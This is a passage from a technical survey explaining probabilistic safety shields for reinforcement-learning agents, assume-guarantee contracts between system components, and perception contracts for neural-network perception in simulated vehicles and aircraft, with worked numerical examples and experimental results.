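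incurred risk = Σ Pr(run so far) × [*Q*min(*s*, *d*) − *V*min(*s*)].

The total must stay within a budget of ν − *V*min(*s*₀), where *s*₀ is the starting state. If a choice would exceed the budget, the shield allows only the safest actions.

The pessimistic shield uses the highest probabilities of harm, *V*max and *Q*max, and measures how much safer the agent has been than the worst possible agent:

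incurred safety = Σ Pr(run so far) × [*V*max(*s*) − *Q*max(*s*, *d*)].

It allows a choice only if this total is at least *V*max(*s*₀) − ν. Until then, the agent may take only the safest actions. Heck and colleagues compare using the optimistic shield to treating the policy as innocent until proven guilty, and using the pessimistic shield to treating it as guilty until proven innocent.

They illustrate both with a system that passes through three stages. At each of the first two, the agent chooses between a safe action and one with a 10 per cent chance of harm. At the third, it faces an unavoidable 10 per cent chance. The lowest achievable risk from the start is therefore 0.1, and the highest is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. The threshold is 0.2. (The paper's introduction gives 0.1 for this system, but then the agent could never take an optional risk, which contradicts the discussion there.)

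Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between the two actions at the first stage. For the optimistic shield, the risky action gives a total risk of at least 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, and the safe one at least 0.1. The average is 0.145, so the incurred risk is 0.145 − 0.1 = 0.045. The budget is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the shield allows the coin toss.

For the pessimistic shield, the risky action could lead to a total risk of 0.271, and the safe one to 0.19 if the agent then takes the risky action at the second stage. A coin toss between the two averages 0.2305, so the incurred safety is 0.271 − 0.2305 = 0.0405. The shield requires 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071, so it blocks the coin toss and makes the agent take the safe action.

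Both shields keep this system within its limit. An agent that takes the risky action whenever it is allowed can do so only once, at the first stage under the optimistic shield and at the second under the pessimistic one, for a total risk of 0.19 either way. A δ-shield with δ = 0.5 would allow the risky action at both stages, for a total risk of 0.271, because at each stage that action's risk is less than twice the lowest possible risk.

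In this system, runs that avoid harm all pass through the same states, so a running total of risk works well. The optimistic shield fails in the five-state example, which has two branches. The harmful action in state 1 adds a risk of 1, but the agent takes that branch with probability 0.5, so the incurred risk is 0.5. This equals the threshold, so the shield allows the action. It allows the harmful action in state 2 for the same reason. An agent that takes the harmful action in whichever of the two states it reaches is therefore certain to cause harm, despite the threshold of 0.5.

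The problem gets worse with more branches. If chance sends the system to one of 100 states with equal probability, a harmful action in any one of them adds only 1 per cent to the incurred risk. An optimistic shield with a threshold of 1 per cent would allow the harmful action in every state, and harm would again be certain.

The pessimistic shield has the opposite problem. It blocks the harmful action in both states, although the limit would allow it in one. In general, the optimistic shield is strongly permissive but only weakly safe, meaning that the choices it allows on any single run could have come from a safe policy. The pessimistic shield is strongly safe but only weakly permissive, meaning that it intervenes only while the choices it has observed could still come from an unsafe policy.

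The δ-shield cannot guarantee even the weak versions. With δ = 0.5, it allows any action whose risk is at most twice that of the safest action. If the safest action carries a 10 per cent risk, the shield allows one with a 20 per cent risk, even when the limit is 10 per cent. If the safest action carries no risk, the shield blocks even an action with a 0.1 per cent risk.

### Saturated shields

Between these extremes, Heck and colleagues look for saturated shields, which are strongly safe and cannot allow any further policy without losing that safety. They prove that every model has at least one such shield for every threshold.

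Most models have many saturated shields. In the five-state example, one allows the harmful action only in state 1 and another allows it only in state 2. Others let the agent take the harmful action with probability at most *p* in state 1 and at most 1 − *p* in state 2, for any *p* between 0 and 1. The total probability of harm is then at most 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5.

The paper's formula for this shield mistakenly limits the probability of γ, the safe action in state 2, instead of δ, the harmful one (unrelated to the δ of the δ-shield). As printed, the formula would let an agent take δ every time it is in state 2, because γ would then have probability zero, which is within any limit. With β, the harmful action in state 1, also allowed up to probability *p*, the total risk could reach 0.5*p* + 0.5, which exceeds the threshold whenever *p* is above zero. Replacing γ with δ corrects the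 formula, and the paper's theorems do not depend on the formula.

None of these shields is best for every agent, because each allows policies that the others block. Designers therefore have to decide where the agent may use its allowed risk, because the safety limit doesn't determine this.

### Building a shield from experience

Linear programming can find a saturated shield for models without loops. For the general case, Heck and colleagues offer a method that moves towards a saturated shield step by step. It starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then goes through a log of situations the agent met and the choices it proposed. For each entry, the method calculates the highest risk that any policy could reach if the shield also allowed that choice. If this risk is within the threshold, the shield allows the choice from then on. Otherwise, the shield keeps blocking the choice.

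Every shield produced along the way is strongly safe. The order of the log matters because allowing a useless risky action early can leave too little room under the threshold for a useful one later. In the five-state example, the shield permits the harmful action that comes first in the log and permanently blocks the other.

A shield can also grow while the agent is operating. During each episode (one complete run from the starting state), the shield stays fixed and the system records the agent's proposals. The system then extends the shield before the next episode. The shield therefore blocks an acceptable risk the first time the agent proposes it in a given situation.

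It seems wasteful to make the agent wait. Why not check each proposal on the spot and allow it immediately if the extended shield would be safe? Heck and colleagues show that this breaks the guarantee, again with the five-state example:

- If the run reaches state 1, the agent proposes the harmful action. Allowing it there gives a worst-case risk of 0.5, so the shield adds it and the agent causes harm.
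- If the run reaches state 2 instead, the shield has not added anything for state 1, because the run never went there. Allowing the harmful action in state 2 also gives a worst-case risk of 0.5, so the shield adds it and the agent causes harm.

Each extended shield is safe if it stays in force for a whole episode. But chance determines which of the two shields the system ends up with, and in each case that shield allows the harmful action available, so the probability of harm is 1. Fixing the shield before the episode begins also fixes which of the two states may be harmful.

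### How the shields performed

Heck and colleagues compared these shields in four simulated environments: a slippery corridor with a pit, a power-management system that must serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out, and two drone-delivery grids. In each, they tested a greedy agent that ignores safety, a timid one trained to prefer safe choices, and one that acts at random. An agent can avoid all risk in any of the four environments.

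The table shows results for the greedy agent on the two drone grids, with a threshold of 20 per cent. The additive δ-shield uses the difference between an action's risk and the lowest risk, rather than their ratio. The memoryless shield ignores history, so it makes the same decision whenever the agent proposes the same choice in the same state.

| Shield | Harm, small grid | Choices allowed, small grid | Harm, large grid | Choices allowed, large grid |
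|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Safest actions only | 0% | 20.7% | 0% | 16.0% |
| Additive δ-shield | 24.0% | 100% | 13.9% | 91.5% |
| Optimistic | 24.2% | 100% | 58.6% | 96.7% |
| Pessimistic | 0% | 20.7% | 0% | 16.0% |
| Built from a log | 20.0% | 65.6% | 20.0% | 74.3% |
| Built between episodes | 16.0% | 53.8% | 19.7% | 73.3% |
| Memoryless, built from a log | 5.4% | 23.9% | 0% | 16.0% |

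The two shields that were built from experience and take history into account were far more permissive than the other safe shields. The pessimistic shield was safe but no better here than a shield that allows only the safest actions. The original δ-shield gave the same result as the safest-actions-only shield in every test, because the lowest possible risk was zero.

The additive δ-shield looked like the best choice on the large grid only by luck. It allowed more than 90 per cent of the greedy agent's choices there and kept the risk below the threshold. In the power-management system, with a threshold of 1 per cent, the same kind of shield never intervened and left the greedy agent's risk at 47.9 per cent. The optimistic shield did worst with the random agent on the large drone grid, where it let through a risk of 78.5 per cent with a threshold of 1 per cent.

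Keeping an agent safe could also greatly restrict its choices. On the small grid, the greedy agent's risk without a shield was only four percentage points over the limit, yet the shield built from a log of a million steps overruled about a third of its choices. More data might reduce that share, because this was the only case in which the shield was still becoming noticeably more permissive after 40,000 steps. The experiments measured how many choices the shields allowed but not how much reward the agents earned, so they don't show how useful the extra choices were.

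Remembering the history usually helped, but in the power-management system the memoryless shield often allowed more than the one with full memory, because a choice approved once in a state was approved for every later visit. With the timid agent and a threshold of 20 per cent, the memoryless shield allowed everything, and the risk was 6.3 per cent.

The computing requirements were moderate. On the small drone grid, the shield that grew between episodes handled about 700 decisions per second, compared with 2,700 for the shield that allowed only the safest actions. It also used about 430 megabytes of extra memory, compared with 2 for the other shield. Longer episodes slowed it down, from 2,200 decisions per second with episodes of 10 steps to 300 with episodes of 200. The largest model had about 87,000 states, far fewer than the roughly 10¹² in the safety model that Jansen and colleagues handled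 in pieces for *Pac-Man*.

### Making the agent declare its risks in advance

Another solution is to get the missing information from the agent. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025), the agent always has a risk allowance, which starts at the overall limit. With each action, the agent must state its allowance for each possible next state. The shield ensures that the average of these new allowances, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, does not exceed the current allowance, and that no state receives less than the lowest risk achievable from there.

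In the five-state example, the agent must divide its allowance of 0.5 before chance picks a state. Causing harm in state 1 requires an allowance of 1 there, which leaves 0 for state 2, so the agent can choose either harmful action but not both.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the total risk stays within the limit during and after training, and that the best policy under the shield earns almost as much reward as the best safe policy without it. The shortfall depends on how precisely the designer computes the lowest risks. The result is consistent with the theorem of Heck and colleagues, which covers shields that can be placed around any policy. With this shield, the agent has to learn to manage a risk allowance, so the shield cannot simply be added to a finished network that outputs only actions.

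### What the designer has to give up

A designer who wants to leave every safe policy untouched has to give up the guarantee on total risk. Engineers can still measure the risk of a particular agent behind a δ-shield or an optimistic shield, and may find it acceptable. But the measurement holds only for that agent, so they have to repeat it whenever they retrain the network. They therefore lose one of the main advantages of a wrapper, a proof that still holds when the component inside changes. This loss matters less for training in simulation, where a crash does no damage and a shield that only reduces crashes is still useful.

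A designer can keep both the guarantee and a simple shield by restricting the agent. The pessimistic shield does this, and so does dividing the risk budget equally among the steps. If a mission has 100 steps and may add 1 percentage point to the lowest achievable risk, a shield that lets each action add at most 0.01 points will stay within the limit without tracking earlier actions. But the agent can then never use the whole point to pass through one narrow gap and avoid a long detour.

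A shield that keeps both the guarantee and much of the agent's freedom needs memory, computation and data from the agent's own behaviour. It suits the agent whose behaviour was logged. If that agent is retrained, the shield is still safe, but it may block many of the new policy's choices until it is extended. This trade-off seems worthwhile for a small model with short episodes.

Whichever shield the designer chooses, the threshold covers one episode, and risk accumulates across episodes as it does across steps. A drone with a 1 per cent risk of crashing on each flight has a 63 per cent chance of crashing at least once if it attempts 100 flights. An operator who wants at most a 1 per cent chance of any crash in those 100 flights has to set the threshold for each flight at about 0.01 per cent.

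## How do assume-guarantee contracts divide a proof between components?

Shields and Simplex designs mostly wrap a single decision-maker and take the rest of the system as given. A car's braking wrapper, for example, relies on a distance reading from another component. To prove the whole car safe, engineers must also prove something about that component, and a single proof about the whole system quickly becomes too large. Assume-guarantee contracts let them prove properties of each component separately and then combine the results.

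### Implementations and environments

A contract is a pair (*A*, *G*), where *A* is an assumption about a component's surroundings and *G* is what the component guarantees when *A* holds. Both are requirements on traces. Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, define who satisfies a contract:

- A valid implementation is a component that satisfies *A* ⇒ *G*, meaning that *G* holds in every run in which *A* holds.
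- A valid environment is one that satisfies *A*.

If *A* is false, *A* ⇒ *G* is true whatever the component does, so even a component that makes its own assumption false counts as a valid implementation.

*Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (Li, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2017) describes two basic checks on a contract. A contract is consistent if at least one implementation of it exists, and compatible if at least one environment satisfies its assumptions. A contract that assumed a road was both dry and icy would pass the first check, because every component would satisfy it, but fail the second, because no road could meet that assumption.

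### Replacing one component with another

A contract refines another if its implementations can replace the other's anywhere. Writing ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", (*A*₁, *G*₁) refines (*A*₂, *G*₂) when

*A*₂ ⇒ *A*₁ and (*G*₁ ∨ ¬*A*₁) ⇒ (*G*₂ ∨ ¬*A*₂).

The first condition means that the new component works wherever the old one did. The second, where *G* ∨ ¬*A* is another way of writing *A* ⇒ *G*, means that the new contract must not allow any behaviour that the old one ruled out. The assumption can therefore only get weaker and the guarantee only stronger.

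Suppose a contract requires a distance estimate accurate to 2 metres in good visibility. An estimator accurate to 1 metre in good or moderate visibility refines the contract. An estimator accurate to 10 centimetres, but only in good visibility on dry roads, does not refine it, because the contract also covers wet roads.

### The contract of a combined system

When two components work together, the system they form has a contract of its own:

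- Assumption: (*A*₁ ∧ *A*₂) ∨ (*A*₁ ∧ ¬*G*₁) ∨ (*A*₂ ∧ ¬*G*₂)
- Guarantee: (*G*₁ ∨ ¬*A*₁) ∧ (*G*₂ ∨ ¬*A*₂)

The guarantee is that both components keep their contracts. The first term of the assumption covers runs in which both components' assumptions hold. The other two, which Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023) call "failure terms" in *Pacti*, cover runs in which a component's assumptions hold but it breaks its guarantee.

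The failure terms let one component's guarantee satisfy the other's assumption, even though valid implementations never produce runs in which those terms are true. Suppose *G*₁ implies *A*₂, and consider any run in which *A*₁ holds. If the first component keeps its guarantee, *A*₂ holds and the first term is true. If it doesn't, the second term is true. So *A*₁ alone is enough to satisfy the combined assumption, and the outside world no longer has to provide *A*₂.

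### A distance estimator and a braking controller

Let *V* mean that visibility is good throughout a run, *e* be the largest error in the distance estimate in metres, and *N* mean that there is no collision. The estimator assumes *V* and guarantees *e* ≤ 2. The braking controller assumes *e* ≤ 3 and guarantees *N*. The formula gives the system's assumption as

(*V* ∧ *e* ≤ 3) ∨ (*V* ∧ *e* > 2) ∨ (*e* ≤ 3 ∧ ¬*N*).

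Every number is either at most 3 or greater than 2, so the first two terms together cover every run with good visibility. The last term describes a crash despite an accurate estimate, which a valid controller never causes. An engineer can drop this term, leaving *V*, because a stronger assumption only weakens the system's contract.

The system's guarantee is

(*e* ≤ 2 ∨ ¬*V*) ∧ (*N* ∨ *e* > 3).

In good visibility, the first bracket gives *e* ≤ 2. That rules out *e* > 3, so the second bracket gives *N*. The system contract is (*V*, *N*), which means that the car does not collide in good visibility. The two teams needed to agree only on the meaning of *e*, and the estimator's error bound could rise from 2 to 3 metres without affecting the proof.

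Now suppose the estimator can guarantee only *e* ≤ 4. The second term of the assumption becomes *V* ∧ *e* > 4, and a run with good visibility and an error of 3.5 metres satisfies none of the three terms. The estimator has met its contract, but the controller's assumption is false, so the controller's contract no longer restricts its behaviour. The proof fails because good visibility is no longer enough, and the car could crash without either team having broken its contract.

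This doesn't show that the car will crash. The controller may well handle an error of 3.5 metres, and the estimator's error may usually be below 4 metres, but nobody has proved either.

Engineers can also run the calculation backwards. Given a contract for the system and one for an existing component, an operation called the quotient gives the weakest contract that the missing component could have. For the system contract (*V*, *N*) and the braking controller, its guarantee is

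(*e* ≤ 3 ∧ *N*) ∨ ¬*V* ∨ (*e* ≤ 3 ∧ ¬*N*),

which simplifies to "if visibility is good, the error is at most 3 metres". The 2-metre estimator refines this contract and the 4-metre one does not.

Narrowing an assumption can sometimes make a failed proof succeed. Incer and colleagues give an example with two buffers in a row, each of which guarantees an output no larger than its input. The first accepts inputs up to 2 but the second only up to 1. The combined contract accepts inputs only up to 1, which keeps the first buffer's output within the second's limit. The same approach would work for an estimator whose error was at most 10 per cent of the distance, because limiting the system to distances up to 30 metres would keep the error within 3 metres. If the estimator guarantees only that its error is at most 4 metres at any distance, limiting the distance does not lower that bound.

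### When each component relies on the other

So far the estimator has affected the controller but not the other way round. In a real car, fast driving might blur the camera image, so the estimator might be accurate only below 20 metres per second. The controller, in turn, keeps below that speed only if the estimate is accurate, so each component assumes what the other guarantees.

Proving that P implies Q and Q implies P doesn't prove either one, because both could be false. Abadi and Plotkin (1992) note in *A Logical View of Composition* that concluding P and Q from these two implications is circular and unsound in general, but works for safety properties under extra conditions.

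*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) illustrates the difference with two tiny programs. One repeatedly copies the variable *d* into *c*, and the other repeatedly copies *c* into *d*. Both variables start at 0.

- The first program guarantees that *c* is always 0, assuming that *d* is always 0. The second guarantees the reverse. Run together, they do keep both variables at 0.
- The first program also guarantees that *c* eventually equals 1, assuming that *d* eventually equals 1, and again the second guarantees the reverse. Run together, they leave both variables at 0 forever, so both guarantees fail.

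The proof of the safety property is by induction over time. Under Abadi and Lamport's definition of a contract, if the assumption has held up to step *n*, the guarantee holds up to step *n* + 1. Both guarantees therefore hold at the first step, before either assumption has been tested. If both guarantees hold up to step *n*, then so do both assumptions, so the guarantees hold up to step *n* + 1 and, by induction, at every step.

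A proof can't establish the liveness property by ruling out a first violation, because there is no particular moment at which the property is first violated. For example, if two drivers meet at a narrow bridge and each promises to cross once the other has crossed, both can wait forever without breaking their promises.

The induction needs three conditions:

- The guarantee must outlast the assumption by a step. Plain *A* ⇒ *G* would also allow a component to break its guarantee first and the environment to break the assumption later. In the car, this means that an error at one step may depend only on the speed at earlier steps.
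- The assumptions must be safety properties.
- The components must control different things. If two components both promise that *x* never decreases provided that *x* never decreases, they have promised nothing.

Abadi and Lamport needed a version of the third condition when they joined two data queues into a longer one. With their usual way of writing specifications, they could complete the proof only after adding the condition that different components' outputs never change at the same instant.

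Researchers have also found rules for liveness. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015) discusses Stark's rule, which excludes circular dependence, and a later rule by McMillan that permits it. A sound rule may still fail to prove a true property. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* shows that several rules already used on large systems are incomplete in this way, typically for liveness properties.

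### Why wrapping each component separately is not enough

Many systems contain several controllers, and engineers might give each its own Simplex wrapper. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) shows how this can go wrong in Quickbot, a small wheeled rover. Quickbot must visit a list of targets without running out of power or hitting anything, and it has no map of the obstacles or power stations. A mission-planning component picks the next destination, and a navigation component steers the rover there.

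Suppose the planner's wrapper sends the rover back to the last power station when the battery runs low. Whether the rover gets there depends on the route navigation chooses. Navigation's wrapper only prevents collisions, so it would allow a long detour. Both wrappers could work as designed and the rover could still run out of power on the way.

One large wrapper around the whole rover would solve this, but engineers would then have to analyse everything at once. With *n* pairs of advanced and baseline controllers, a central decision module would have 2ⁿ combinations to choose from. Phan and colleagues instead keep one wrapper per component and connect them through contracts:

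- The wheels, sensors and inner control loop guarantee basic physical facts, such as the rover's top speed.
- Navigation assumes those facts. It guarantees that the rover hits nothing and that, whenever the planner is in recharge mode, the way back costs at most 1 + ε times the energy spent since the last station. The constant ε allows for errors in retracing the path.
- The planner assumes that limit on energy. It guarantees that the battery always holds more than the trip back requires.

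Each component's guarantee satisfies the next component's assumption, so the rover never runs out of power. The components also send information back to one another, and the design delays this feedback by one clock tick to avoid circularity.

The planner's decision module switches to recharge mode when the battery level *B* satisfies

*B* ≤ *E*forward + *E*turn + *E*back + (1 + ε)*E*spent.

The first three terms are the most energy the rover could use to drive on until the next decision, turn round, and return to its current position. The last term is the energy needed to go from that position to the station. Deriving this rule doesn't require looking inside the navigation component, because the component's contract supplies the last term.

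Navigation's energy guarantee applies only in recharge mode. Until then, its advanced controller can take any route that avoids obstacles. As soon as the planner switches, the guarantee takes effect, and the advanced controller cannot meet it. The planner therefore signals navigation to switch at the same moment to a controller that retraces the rover's recorded path. Phan and colleagues call this coordinated switching. They also require the baseline controllers to be safe as a group, because all of them may be in control at once.

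In a simulation with a battery of 100 units, the first three terms came to about 5.6 units. The rover reached its first target. On the way to the second, it switched to recharge mode with 29.07 units left. It retraced its path to the last station and arrived with 0.07 units left. After recharging, it reached the second target by another route.

Such a small remainder shows that the rule wastes little energy, but also that the result depends heavily on the model. The simulation set ε to zero, and the proofs assume that the rover retraces its path exactly, that it can stop instantly, and that obstacles never move. Phan and colleagues left errors in motion and sensing to future work.

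They apply the same method to a deadline for visiting all the targets, this time with a map. Navigation guarantees an upper limit on the travel time between any two points under its baseline controller. The planner switches when waiting another step could leave too little time to visit the remaining targets at that pace.

### What current tools can compute

Older tools such as OCRA and AGREE check whether existing contracts fit together. Pacti, which Incer and colleagues introduced in 2023, also computes new contracts, including compositions and quotients. Its first version handled contracts made of linear inequalities, such as "the output is at most twice the input plus one".

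The exact formulas soon become unreadable, because each operation produces a longer expression that still contains signals inside the system. Pacti removes these signals and uses the failure terms to simplify the assumption, then drops those terms. The resulting contract may be weaker than the exact one, but it is still correct. Pacti rejects loops in which the components' assumptions depend on each other's outputs. Its inequalities have no built-in order of steps, which Abadi and Lamport's induction requires.

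In 2026, Narter and colleagues extended Pacti to a class of temporal requirements called GR(1). A GR(1) contract can specify what holds at the start, what holds at every step, and what happens infinitely often, which is a liveness property.

They tested the extension on a model of automated emergency braking. A supervisor sets a target speed from the distance to an obstacle, and the vehicle follows it to within half a metre per second. The supervisor classes distances below 10 metres as urgent, 10 to 15 metres as a warning, and anything beyond that as clear. When the road is clear, it may command any speed from a tenth to a fifth of the distance, in metres per second. But the vehicle's contract assumes that a command to keep moving is at least 2 metres per second. With an obstacle 16 metres away, the supervisor could command 1.6 metres per second, which violates that assumption.

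Pacti found this mismatch and added a condition that neither contract contained: whenever the road counts as clear, the obstacle must be at least 20 metres away. Together with the other rules, this condition requires that an obstacle never be between 15 and 20 metres away. Ordinary traffic would soon violate that assumption, so engineers would need to change a contract, for example by having the vehicle accept slower commands.

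The tool also calculated the requirements for a replacement supervisor. The supervisor's commanded speed must never exceed the distance minus 1.5, which leaves a metre of clearance after one second and half a metre for the vehicle's error. On a clear road, it must also repeatedly command at least 2 metres per second. Both calculations together took less than a second.

The tool can be much slower on larger problems. On one set of artificial test problems, removing two internal signals took 0.06 seconds and removing six took 27 seconds. With eight, the tool had not finished after ten minutes. In 16,000 random checks it never produced an incorrect result, but its assumptions were often stricter than necessary. In nontrivial cases, the procedure for deriving assumptions gave the exact answer 35 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for guarantees. When the tool fails to show that one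 contract refines another, the refinement may still hold.

Tools restrict the logic partly because the general problem is hard. A component has to meet its contract without knowing its future inputs, so no component can reliably "brake one second before a pedestrian steps out", even though some runs satisfy that requirement. Oca, Hermo and Bolotov, in *A Correct Algorithm for Identifying Independent Variable Sets in Reactive Systems*, explain that a component can meet (*A*, *G*) exactly when some strategy ensures *A* ⇒ *G* for every possible sequence of inputs. For unrestricted linear temporal logic, deciding whether such a strategy exists can take time doubly exponential in the contract's length.

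### Contracts that hold with a given probability

A learned estimator can rarely guarantee that its error never exceeds 2 metres. Li and colleagues put probabilities inside the assumptions and guarantees, as in "at every moment, the room is at a comfortable temperature with probability at least 80 per cent". The definitions of implementation, environment and refinement stay the same. The probabilities are hard to calculate because they often have no exact formula, so they use cautious approximations for certain linear systems with random disturbances. The contract is consistent if the stricter approximation has a solution, and may be consistent even if it has none.

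Adding probabilities also changes which contracts fit together. An estimator that is accurate to 2 metres with 99 per cent probability does not satisfy a controller's assumption that the error is always at most 3 metres. The controller needs a contract that specifies what happens in the other 1 per cent of cases.

Small risks also add up over a run, as they do with permissive shields. If each of 100 camera frames has a 1 per cent chance of being inaccurate, and the contract doesn't specify how errors in different frames are related, every run could contain one inaccurate frame.

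Incer and colleagues used Pacti to work out how reliably a car must recognise pedestrians at a crossing. They required a probability of safe behaviour that rises as the car gets closer, and had already estimated how the controller's safety depends on the recognition rate. The quotient gave a minimum recognition rate of about 96 per cent at a distance of 1 unit and 71 per cent at 5 units. Engineers would then compare these figures with the network's results on a test set. The calculation connecting the two contracts is a proof, but the evidence that the network meets its own contract is statistical and depends on how closely the test images match conditions on the road.

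## Can a contract be written for a learned perception module?

The distance estimator in the last section had a contract that limited its error to 2 metres in good visibility. If the estimator is a neural network that works on camera images, nobody can prove that it meets this contract, because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian 40 metres away. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues add in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) that developers typically train such networks on labelled examples without formal requirements, which leaves nothing to verify them against.

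A wrapper that takes its readings from the network inherits the network's errors. Suppose a car can brake at 8 metres per second squared and a pedestrian is 40 metres ahead, but the network estimates the distance as 60 metres. The wrapper correctly calculates that the car can stop within 60 metres from 31 metres per second, and allows that speed. If the car is travelling that fast, it will hit the pedestrian at 18 metres per second even if it brakes fully at once.

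To write a contract for a learned perception module, engineers can either measure how the network behaves and prove that the rest of the system tolerates that behavior, or work out what the rest of the system requires of the network and check the network against those requirements.

### Perception contracts

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, take the measuring route. A perception contract is a map *M* that gives, for each true state *x*, a set *M*(*x*) of allowed outputs. It must meet two conditions:

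- **Conformance:** in every state and environment that the contract covers, the module's real output lies in *M*(*x*).
- **Correctness:** the system stays safe even if the module may return any value in *M*(*x*) at every step.

If both hold, the real system is safe, because the real module is one of the modules that the proof allows for.

A contract must be loose enough for the network to satisfy and tight enough to prove the system safe. For a pedestrian at 40 metres, almost every network would satisfy a contract that allowed any estimate from 0 to 1,000 metres, but no car could be safe with it. Allowing only an estimate of exactly 40 metres would make the safety proof easy, but no real network would conform. The permitted error can also vary with the system's state. For example, a landing system might tolerate large errors far from the runway and only small ones near the ground.

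In practice, engineers can start with a crude region that certainly contains every state the system can reach, then use the contract to prove a much tighter bound. This avoids the apparent circularity in the definition, which requires the contract to cover every reachable state before the proof has established which states those are.

### Building a contract from data

Engineers can run the perception module but cannot analyse it, so they construct the contract from samples:

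1. They sample states and environments, such as aircraft positions and lighting conditions, and record the module's estimate for each.
2. They fit a function to the estimates by regression. This gives the centre of *M*(*x*), so the contract can absorb a consistent bias.
3. They fit a radius around the centre that is large enough to contain a chosen share of the estimates.

Let *p̂* be the share of the *n* samples that lie inside the contract, and *p* the true share under the same sampling distribution. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, says that with probability at least 1 − δ,

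*p* ≥ *p̂* − √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*).

Engineers need about 34,500 samples to keep the gap within one percentage point with δ = 0.1 per cent. The inequality strictly applies only to a contract chosen before sampling, but the procedure fits the contract to the same samples it uses to measure conformance, so the measured share is probably a little too high. Checking the finished contract on fresh data would correct for this.

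If the fitted contract is too loose for the safety proof, an algorithm called DaRePC refines it. DaRePC calculates every state the system could reach if the module's estimates fell anywhere inside the contract. If all these states meet the safety requirement, it stops. If at some moment none of them do, it reports a counterexample. If only some do, it splits the set of starting positions, drops the environments in which the module performs badly, and fits a new contract to what remains. A successful run produces a contract and the conditions under which it applies.

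### Landing an aircraft by camera

Li and colleagues tested this on a simulated aircraft that starts its approach 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point and 120 metres up. A neural network finds key points of the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation estimates the aircraft's position and orientation from them. The aircraft must stay inside a series of boxes that shrink towards touchdown. The researchers varied the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun.

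For one set of starting positions, DaRePC succeeded after 12 refinements, with 92.4 per cent of the samples inside the contract. The contract excluded most very dim and very bright conditions, as well as a pocket of nearly normal brightness in which glare from the sun hid the key points. Dimmer ambient light at the same sun angles was not a problem, because the sun compensated for it. An engineer who wrote the operating conditions by hand could easily have missed both effects.

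The researchers then simulated 30 landings in the accepted conditions, and all 30 were safe. Of 10 landings in the rejected conditions, 8 were unsafe. For another set of starting positions, the algorithm returned a counterexample, and all 30 landings simulated from it failed.

In their other case study, a simulated drone flew through a series of gates in varying fog and light. Its perception was so sensitive that they aimed for only 70 per cent conformance, and they reached 72.4 per cent. All 20 test flights in the accepted conditions were safe, compared with 1 of 20 outside them.

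DaRePC was good at telling favourable conditions from unfavourable ones, but the safety proof assumes full conformance. Conformance was 92.4 per cent, so about one estimate in 13 falls outside the contract, and the proof does not cover what happens after that. One of the 30 safe landings strayed outside the range of states the algorithm had calculated. Conformance was higher along the simulated flight paths, at 98.6 per cent for the landings and 93.6 per cent for the drone. These higher rates are encouraging, but 30 landings without a failure are also compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10 per cent.

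Li and colleagues acknowledge that the approach makes sense only if operating conditions follow the same distribution as the samples. The contract does not cover an aircraft that meets a kind of haze absent from the simulator.

### Correcting the estimate while driving

A perception contract starts from the true state, but a car on the road has only the estimate. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, therefore run the contract backwards. For an estimate *y*, they collect every state that could have produced it:

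*M*⁻¹(*y*) = {*x* : *y* ∈ *M*(*x*)}.

The controller then acts as if the riskiest of these states were the true one. If the car in front appears to be 20 metres away and the error may be up to 5 metres, the controller brakes as if the gap were 15 metres.

The corrected system provably never leaves its safe set if the perception module conforms to the contract and any command that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. This is because the true state is among the candidates, so the state the controller picks is at least as risky as the true one. A command that is safe in the picked state is therefore safe in the true state too.

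The assumption about risk is natural for braking, since a car that brakes hard enough for a gap of 15 metres is also safe with a gap of 20. It is more doubtful for steering, because when the car might be near either edge of its lane, a sharp right turn is correct if it is at the left edge but dangerous if it is at the right. Miao and colleagues chose their measure of risk, which covers both braking and steering, by trial and error.

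The experiments used 54 simulated scenarios, combining three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe. With two widely used networks, one for detecting vehicles and one for detecting lanes, all but the clear-weather scenarios were unsafe, 45 in total. The correction made 33 of these safe and lengthened the journeys by 2.8 per cent on average.

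Miao and colleagues traced all 12 remaining failures to moments when the true state was not among the candidates. In separate test data, the candidates included the true state 91.2 per cent of the time. They can miss it because they come from another neural network, trained on about 5,000 examples, rather than from inverting a proven contract. The guarantee therefore depends on a second learned component.

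The steering controller also made a large difference. With the same perception networks and weather, the correction rescued all 15 unsafe scenarios with one controller but only 6 of 15 with another. This is probably because different controllers take the car to different positions, where the camera records different images. If so, engineers cannot assume that conformance measured with one controller carries over to another.

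### Starting from what the system needs

Păsăreanu and colleagues work in the opposite direction. They leave the network out of the analysis, model only the controller and the vehicle, and let the perception estimates take any value. An algorithm then computes the weakest assumption about perception, meaning that a perception module keeps the system safe exactly when it meets the assumption.

The algorithm uses the same kind of backward search that finds a shield's safe set, but it restricts the network's estimates instead of the agent's actions. The assumption consists of the sequences of estimates that cannot lead to a violation.

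The example is an aircraft that taxis by camera. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading angle. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and 35 degrees of its direction. The researchers divided each quantity into three ranges, which gives nine possible readings.

The results show that safety does not require accurate perception everywhere. Suppose the aircraft is on the right of the taxiway and pointing further right, so that it has to turn left. Three readings from the network are safe, because the controller turns left in response to each: the correct one, central but pointing right, and on the right but pointing straight ahead. The other six readings are unsafe. Developers can test or train a network against such requirements, which are easier to meet than a requirement to be correct every time.

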